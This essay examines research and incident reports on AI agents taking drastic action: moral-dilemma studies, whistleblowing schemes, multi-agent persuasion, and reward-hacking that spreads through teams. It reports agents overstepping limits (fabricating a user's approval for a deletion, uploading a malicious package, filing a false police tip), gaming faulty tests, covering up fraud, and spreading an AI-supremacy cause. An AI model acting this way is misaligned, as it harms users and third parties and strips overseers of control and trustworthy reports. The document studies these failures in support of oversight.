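Other evidence suggests that language models are more reluctant than people to intervene. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave several chatbots and 285 Americans the same 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. In dilemmas where following a moral rule would lead to a worse overall outcome, the models usually favoured inaction, and did so more strongly than the people.

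A second study, with 474 people, found the same bias and another one. Most of the models tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. A model that favoured inaction when "no" meant leaving things alone could favour action when the question was reworded so that "no" meant acting. A third study found both biases in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. A fourth compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and traced the biases to that training.

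The study counts against the idea of a model as a moral radical, because a model whose moral advice changes with the wording of the question does not hold a strong conviction. It is weaker evidence about agents, because an agent decides whether to do something like email the FDA without anyone asking it a yes-or-no question, and the models in the study are now about two years old.

Refusal training also holds agents back, but mainly from harm that somebody requests. If an agent decides during a routine task that it ought to lock a user out, it has no harmful request to refuse. Developers have to train models separately not to take drastic action on their own initiative, for instance with written rules to raise concerns or decline to take part instead.

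Holding back can also be wrong, as it was for General Halder. The experiments in *I must delete the evidence* (2026) put agents in situations where their company's goals conflicted with ethical norms, and some agents explicitly covered up fraud and violent crime. This is strong evidence that agents are not generally ready to intervene. The paper also criticises a set of tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of these tests examined whether a model would secretly report illegal activity to the Chinese or American authorities, but the researchers never specified what it ought to do, so the same result could be judged either disloyal or conscientious.

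### Why a model's moral answers do not predict its conduct

A model may recommend inaction when presented with a dilemma, email a regulator when acting as an agent, and help hide a crime in another test. Differences between these situations affect what a model does, which helps explain the apparent inconsistency.

The first difference is that an agent has to notice the moral issue among everything else it is working on, whereas a dilemma states it in the question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a language model plus a *harness*, the program that prompts the model, runs its tools and feeds the results back to it. At each turn of this loop, the model mostly has to choose the next step of its task. The falsified trial data may be one file among hundreds, and the only instruction may be to finish the report by noon. Agrawal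 and colleagues found that agents reported misconduct less often when their assigned task was more complex.

Training is another reason a model's actions may differ from what it says, because it learns to hold conversations and to complete tasks in different exercises. A small share of the computer tasks used to train Mythos 5.1 showed a login screen but supplied no password. Models that guessed a common password could get through and earn a reward. Anthropic then tested its models on other tasks with login screens, and every model tested tried to guess the credentials in every run. Those models would very probably say no if someone asked them whether it is acceptable to guess a stranger's password.

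People also show a gap between what they say and what they do. In one experiment, answers to trolley problems did not predict who would give a mouse an electric shock. But people often fail to act on a belief because acting is frightening or requires sacrifice. An agent faces neither obstacle, so its answers in a moral test don't guarantee that it will hold back. A model could condemn violence and still do something destructive because a training exercise rewarded similar behaviour. It could also write a convincing defence of sabotage without attempting any.

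Moral questionnaires are therefore a poor way to find a dangerous agent. Researchers would learn more by giving the agent realistic work and tools that look real, and by running each scenario with and without an instruction to be bold.

### Persistence mistaken for conscience

Most of the drastic actions AI agents have taken outside fictional scenarios seem to have had nothing to do with morality. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

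In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. No public evidence suggests that the model was trying to bring a killer to justice, though the tip could easily be mistaken for an act of conscience.

Agents also work around restrictions inside companies. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Fable 5.1, the same model as Mythos 5.1 with more safeguards, and found such behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. In one instance, the system required a user's explicit approval before a deletion, and the model made up a quotation in which the user gave it. The deletion would have freed computing power that an experiment needed. Anthropic reads its results as weak evidence that the model is overeager to finish tasks, not that it seeks control for its own sake.

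In the investigation of the cybersecurity incidents, which involved more serious behaviour, Anthropic similarly identified a willingness to take harmful actions "in the narrow pursuit of a task". In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the public repository from which people install most Python software.

None of these cases should count as moral radicalism without evidence that the agent acted for a moral reason. Researchers can look for that evidence more directly in an AI agent than in a person, because they can run the same scenario many times and change one thing. They could remove the wrongdoing but keep the task and the obstacle. If the agent still forged the approval, a moral objection to the wrongdoing did not cause the forgery. They could also keep the wrongdoing but make the task easy to finish. If the agent still stopped to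 email a regulator, it would be acting against its task, and a moral explanation would be more plausible.

An agent's written reasoning is useful evidence of why it acted, but it can mislead, as a manifesto can. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, models sometimes used a clue to answer a question without mentioning the clue in their reasoning. A moral explanation for an action may be the real cause, or it may be the kind of explanation that usually accompanies such an action.

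Developers need to teach an agent that persists too much to stop at obstacles. That lesson might make no difference to an agent that intervenes on moral grounds, since the Opus 4 agent that emailed the FDA met no obstacle.

### Whether agents should be able to report wrongdoing

Developers have to decide what agents may do if they come across serious wrongdoing. In *Whistleblowing and the machine*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that in some contexts an agent has a duty to report evidence of severe wrongdoing by the organisation that made or deployed it. They oppose what they call "random snitching", such as improvised emails to the authorities or posts on social media. They say an agent should escalate in a fixed order, first to the organisation's own compliance office, then to an independent auditor and finally to a regulator.

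Under the scheme, a report counts as protected whistleblowing only if it goes through an authorised channel and concerns wrongdoing by the organisation. The agent must also have had privileged access to the information, and reliable evidence must not contradict its claim. The report must start at the lowest reporting level unless the matter is urgent, though it can move up if the compliance office fails to act. Investigators then replace the agent's identity with a pseudonym. Any other disclosure of confidential information to outsiders is a breach that the institution can punish.

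Opus 4's email about the drug trial would mostly have failed these conditions. The planned destruction of evidence might have justified going straight to the FDA if the company had authorised that channel, but nothing in the scheme would have justified sending a copy to journalists.

Slavkovik and colleagues give a more modest example of such reporting. Studies have found that some websites collect personal data even when visitors refuse consent. A program that recorded the refusal could detect the collection and alert the company. If nothing changed, it could report the problem to an auditor, and eventually to the visitors and regulators. No human employee could watch every transaction, and visitors cannot see what happens to their data. A reporting channel also gives an agent a legitimate option, so it may be less likely to act on its own.

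The scheme does not let agents inform on their users in the same way. Slavkovik and colleagues mention a smart speaker that overhears people planning a terrorist attack and a smart house that detects a teenager smoking marijuana and calls the police. They treat these cases as possible exceptions to confidentiality and favour very strong privacy in the home.

The main argument against machine whistleblowing is that an accurate agent could still accuse a great many innocent people. Suppose that agents review the records of a million company projects, and that 100 of these contain serious fraud. The agents recognise 95% of the real frauds and wrongly see fraud in only 1 in 1,000 of the honest projects. They will make 95 correct accusations and about 1,000 false ones, so the share that are correct is

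95 / (95 + 1,000) ≈ 9%

If the agents write straight to regulators and newspapers, more than nine in ten of their reports will be wrong. A compliance officer can phone the people involved and look at records that the agents never saw. If compliance officers dismissed nine in ten of the false accusations and none of the true ones, about half of the remaining reports would be correct (95 / 195). This is a reason to prefer the ladder to improvised emails, but people would have to do a lot of checking.

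The ladder can fail if the executives who planned the fraud control the compliance office, because an early warning would give them time to destroy the evidence. The exception for urgent cases is meant for this, but an agent has to judge the urgency before anyone can review its decision. Human movements have had trouble with such conditional rules because somebody can always claim the condition has been met. A competitor could also plant forged documents to set off an investigation, and a reporting channel gives hackers another way into private data. Slavkovik and colleagues acknowledge the dangers of false reports and security breaches and want safeguards against both.

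Hiding the agent's identity may also achieve little. A human whistleblower needs anonymity to avoid being fired. According to the paper, an AI agent's producer can monitor and modify its internal operation, so the producer could probably work out which agent had reported it and retrain the model to stop reporting. Companies also have little reason to build such agents, which cost money and might expose their makers.

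The law is also unclear. A 2019 EU directive requires channels for reporting violations and protects people who use them from retaliation. Slavkovik and colleagues ask whether it would protect an engineer who builds a system to report violations automatically, and who would be liable for a false accusation.

In its written guidance, Anthropic asks its models to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now. A model can still refuse to help with a fraud that endangers patients and tell the user why. Refusing does little harm if the model has misunderstood, since the user can explain or do the work without it. But the user can also do the work without it if the fraud is real, and then the patients are no safer unless someone else speaks up.

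## How groups of AI agents could strengthen or restrain one another

Companies increasingly run AI agents in teams that divide up a job, exchange messages and build on one another's files. An agent's teammates might object to a drastic plan, as members of a movement sometimes do, but they might also lead the agent into something it would not have done alone.

Most of the evidence comes from simulations that test one part of this process at a time, such as how discussion affects moral judgements or whether agents imitate a teammate who breaks a rule. No group in these experiments reasoned its way to an attack.

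### Moral judgements in groups of two and three

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave moral dilemmas to GPT-4.1 and five models that anyone can download, including Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3. Each model judged the dilemmas alone and in groups of two or three copies of itself. The copies discussed each case for six rounds, tried to agree and then reflected privately. They rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for the greater good.

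Groups of AI agents accepted more harm than single agents in "personal" dilemmas, where someone directly harms one person, such as by pushing them, to save five. The odds of a higher acceptability rating were about 1.8 times as high in groups (e^0.594 ≈ 1.81). Discussion made no clear difference in "impersonal" dilemmas, such as flipping a switch that kills one person and saves many. All six models became more accepting in groups, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 the most, though GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three.

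Earlier chatbots, when asked alone, tended to favour inaction if helping more people meant breaking a rule. Discussion may weaken that restraint.

Human groups shift in the same direction as groups of AI models. In the most detailed human study that Keshmirian and colleagues cite, people in groups cared more about consequences but respected moral rules as much as before. The pattern varied across models. On a questionnaire designed to separate these motives, being in a group made GPT-4.1 more willing to act only when the best action broke a rule. For the six models together, the only clear shift was in cases where the best action broke no rule. Both results were barely statistically significant.

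On another questionnaire, Keshmirian and colleagues write that groups became more impartial overall. That is hard to reconcile with their figures for individual models, where impartiality did not clearly rise in any of the six. Acceptance of harming someone as a means to an end clearly rose in five.

The shift resembles human group polarisation, although copies of one model have fewer new arguments to offer one another than people do. The six rounds also gave the agents more time to reconsider, so being in a group may not be the only cause. The groups only rated imaginary cases, and those ratings are poor evidence of what they would do with real tools.

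### An agent that sets out to persuade another

In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026), Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues paired an "influencer" agent with a "target" agent that played a human character. They created 3,309 characters, each based on one person's answers to a large American survey. The influencer found out which belief mattered to the character, and the two agents then talked for 30 turns. In some conversations the influencer tried to make that belief more extreme, and in others it promoted a belief the character considered unimportant. In control conversations it discussed the same topics neutrally.

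Every five turns, the researchers asked the target how important the belief was and how it felt about the belief's supporters and opponents. They also asked how much money and time it would give to the belief, and whether it would support violent protest or go to war for it. Targets became more extreme than the controls on every measure. Reinforcing a belief that already mattered had a stronger effect than promoting an unimportant one. Promoting an unimportant belief increased support for violent protest only slightly, and not until about ten turns had passed.

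When the influencer reinforced an important belief, the target's answers about a related belief also became more extreme, while its answers about an unimportant belief changed little. Seckin and colleagues take this as evidence that the target was not merely giving higher numbers as the conversation went on. But a model good at playing a consistent character might produce the same pattern.

"Radicalization" is a strong word for these results. One of the important beliefs was that spending time outdoors improves well-being, and one of the unimportant ones was that mountains are more inspiring than beaches. A model that reports more willingness to go to war over the belief about mountains may only be matching the tone of the conversation. Rewording the question about war also changed the results, apparently because one version triggered the model's safety training.

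The main experiment used a single small model, Llama 3.1 8B, though two other open models gave similar results. The targets answered survey questions and had no money to donate and no one to fight. If the finding carries over to working agents, an agent firmly committed to protecting animals, for example, might be easier to push further in that direction than a neutral one.

### Five extremists among 104 agents

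A persuasive agent could have more effect in a large population, where each agent it influences may influence others. In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) simulated an election with 99 ordinary agents and five extremists instructed never to change their views. The extremists supported an outsider candidate and claimed that the system was rigged. All the agents rated their attitudes on seven-point scales, including their willingness to spread unverified rumours and to support dismantling the political system.

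The researchers measured how many points the average rating moved towards the extremists' position.

| Model | All 104 agents, at the end | The 99 ordinary agents, after one round | The 99 ordinary agents, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.78 | 2.79 | 2.72 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.89 | 2.78 | 2.83 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2.86 | 2.82 | 2.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.90 | 2.46 | 0.74 |

The main averages include the extremists, who stayed at the end of the scale because the researchers told them to. Leaving them out makes little difference for three of the models but lowers Claude's figure by almost a fifth. The Claude agents at first moved nearly as far as the others, then largely moved back. Chen and colleagues found no refusals that would explain this, so it is unclear what restrained the Claude agents.

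It is also unclear how much of the shift the extremists caused, because the researchers compared the final ratings with a survey taken before the agents interacted and did not run the same discussions without extremists. In a second scenario, about a financial crisis, the ordinary agents shifted by 2.79 points with one extremist, 2.80 with five and 2.76 with ten. One extremist may have been enough to cause the shift, or the agents might have become alarmed anyway after five rounds of reading and writing about failing banks.

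Chen and colleagues did include a proper comparison in a third experiment, a repeated game in which agents could cooperate or exploit one another. The extremists always refused to cooperate. Among GPT-5.5 agents, the cooperation rate fell from 95.4% without extremists to 83.0% with them. More than a third of that drop comes from counting the extremists themselves, because the rate would have fallen to about 90.8% (95.4% × 99/104) even if the other 99 agents had behaved exactly as before. Some of the rest is probably self-defence, since the ordinary agents in the published examples mostly stopped cooperating with partners who kept exploiting them.

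### Cheating by example

Agents can also influence one another without trying to persuade anyone. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass it. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

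When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of one another's work, which marked any program that passed the tests as accepted. Of the agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The agents were only trying to finish a task, and they imitated earlier cheating rather than acting on moral conviction. They did not argue that cheating was right, and in their written reasoning they often noted that the system had accepted it before. The record also showed them a method that worked. The slaughterhouse fire in Oregon may have encouraged other arsonists in much the same way, though those arsonists already had a cause.

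Most of the evidence comes from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, on one kind of task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the 17 experiments. Other models behaved differently. GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time without an accepted cheat in the record and 86% of the time with one. For gpt-5.6-terra, the rates were 17% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

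### Causes that spread between agents

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, came closer to testing how moral beliefs spread. They had six agents work on a shared coding project and instructed one of them to promote a cause, such as the welfare of whales or the supremacy of AI over humans. A group of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents enthusiastically took up the cause of whale welfare and began designing a project to translate whale calls.

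Harmful causes spread less well than benign ones. Agents based on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 took up the cause of AI supremacy, but those based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 did not. Some converted agents discussed isolating or "purging" teammates that had not joined, although seriously harmful actions were rare.

The researchers had refined the messages over many trials by keeping the ones that spread best, so an ordinary argument would probably spread less well. Ideas also tended to fade or change as agents passed them on. Papadopoulos and colleagues looked at a real social network for AI agents and found several attempts to start this kind of spread, but no evidence of great success.

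### Why copies of one model are unlike a human movement

A company can run thousands of copies of the same model at once. The copies share their training, so an argument that misleads one is likely to mislead many others. Members of a human movement differ much more in temperament and experience, so their mistakes are more independent.

In a group of 1,000 people, each person might have an independent 0.2% chance of accepting a mistaken argument for violence, while 1,000 copies of a model might have the same chance but always respond identically.

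| | Average number misled | Chance that at least one is misled | Chance that all are misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent people | 2 | 86% | Practically zero |
| 1,000 identical copies | 2 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

In a large group of people, someone is likely to make a mistake that any one person would rarely make. This problem, called the unilateralist's curse, would hardly affect 1,000 copies of the same AI agent if they all responded to a mistaken argument in the same way. The argument would persuade none of them 499 times out of 500, but the other time it would persuade all of them, leaving none to object.

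The copies are therefore safer if a single attacker could do all the damage. They are more dangerous if the harm grows with the number who take part, or if the group relies on its members to stop one another. They would also be vulnerable to someone who kept trying. If 500 different arguments each had an independent 0.2% chance of persuading every copy, the chance that at least one would succeed is

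1 − 0.998^500 ≈ 0.63

or about 63%.

Copies of a model do not respond identically, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and agents in a team may have different files and instructions. In the first round of Vaid's team experiment, before any agent had seen another's work, 133 of 408 agents cheated, though all used the same model. Members of a human movement are also not fully independent of one another.

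Agents can also become more alike by copying one another. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of 50 copies of the same model. They repeatedly picked one agent, told it what all the others thought and asked which of two opinions it supported. On one question about gender, groups of Gemma 3 27B agents that began evenly split always ended up on the side the model leans towards. When about 45 of the 50 began on the other side, virtually every group stayed there. On energy, the groups always came to favour renewables over fossil fuels, however opinion was split at the start.

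These agents had no memory and no evidence except the majority view, so the results probably exaggerate conformity. They still suggest that a group of copies may settle on a view most of them would have rejected if asked alone.

### Whether agents could act as brakes on one another

Members of human movements restrain one another mainly through argument, reputation and the wish to stay on good terms with comrades. An AI agent may not care about its reputation, but it can respond to an argument, and its operators can give another agent or a person the power to block its actions.

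#### Dissenting agents

Vaid's experiments are good evidence that objections can reduce cheating among AI agents. In teams where one of six teammates had cheated, 61 of 80 agents also cheated if nobody objected. When an honest agent warned in the team chat that the test was faulty and that the rules forbade cheating, 12 did, and after two warnings 2 did. In networks of 256 agents, 12% were cheating after three rounds with warnings, compared with 30% without them.

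Agents were much more likely to cheat despite a warning if it came after the record had marked the cheat as accepted. In that case 82% cheated, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. Setting a good example in silence did not help. Agents that saw six honest teammates fail the test cheated 14% of the time, while none of those with an empty record did.

Papadopoulos and colleagues got even stronger results by warning agents in advance. A short paragraph about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune to them, and some warned agents persuaded converted ones to give up the idea. Operators could easily add such a warning. It might be less effective against a plain moral argument, which includes no request to pass it on and so does not look like an attack.

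Operators can also keep a dissenter in the group. In human groups, doubters tend to leave and the remaining members become more extreme, but an agent assigned to object cannot leave. Keshmirian and colleagues recommend testing dissenting voices in moral discussions, though they have not yet done so. A copy of the same model may be a weak dissenter, because the argument that persuaded the others could persuade it too.

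Agents do not always object on their own initiative. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real incident in which bad behaviour seems to have spread through a swarm of agents, with no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop it. In an experiment cited by Vaid, agents did report a cheat to the group but had no means of stopping it.

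#### Different models

If copies share the same weaknesses, one remedy is to mix models from different companies. Vaid's results are somewhat encouraging, because a team that included Claude Opus 5.5 would have had at least one member that reported the fault. But no model is reliable in every situation. In another study Vaid mentions, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

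Different models also make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of *r*, they provide about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise that above about 2.6 (1 / 0.391). All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would have been expected to fail together on fewer than one. By the same measure, human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the three sets of questions that Kohli used.

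AI forecasters also tend to make similar errors. Spiro's *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and cites typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, those three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, compared with 1.9 to 2.5 for three people. More accurate models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they tend to share more of their errors.

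Most of this research concerns questions with a right answer, and there is less evidence on moral questions. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), leading models agreed on about 91% of ethical judgements, only slightly more than the 88% agreement among human annotators. But *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) reports that when a dilemma divided people almost evenly, even the best models often settled on a single answer, usually that the conduct was acceptable. All six models that Keshmirian and colleagues tested also became more accepting of harm after discussion, so a mixed group might well do the same.

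#### Reviewers

A reviewer can block an agent's action without persuading the agent. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer read each program before accepting it and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated, although the record almost always marked it as rejected. Hiding rejected work from the other agents might reduce this imitation, but Vaid did not test that.

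A reviewer gives less protection if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose an agent proposes a harmful action in 1 of every 100 tasks. A reviewer that approves 5% of those proposals would let through 1 harmful action in 2,000 tasks. If the reviewer is a copy of the same model and accepts the agent's argument 60% of the time, it would let through 12.

A human reviewer is less likely to share a model's particular weaknesses and can call someone to check a claim. A person who blocks an agent's drastic response to apparent fraud can still pass the evidence to someone with the authority to investigate. But none of these experiments on groups of agents tested human reviewers. In the closest experiment, Vaid added a line to the record to tell agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat and penalised the cheater. The share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to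 68%.

People also cannot check everything. If 256 agents each took 20 actions an hour, one person spending 30 seconds on each action would need about 43 hours to review an hour's work. Human approval is practical only for a small share of actions, such as deleting data, locking out a user or writing to outsiders. The approval must also reach the system through a channel that agents cannot write to, because at least one agent has already invented a quotation of its user approving a deletion.
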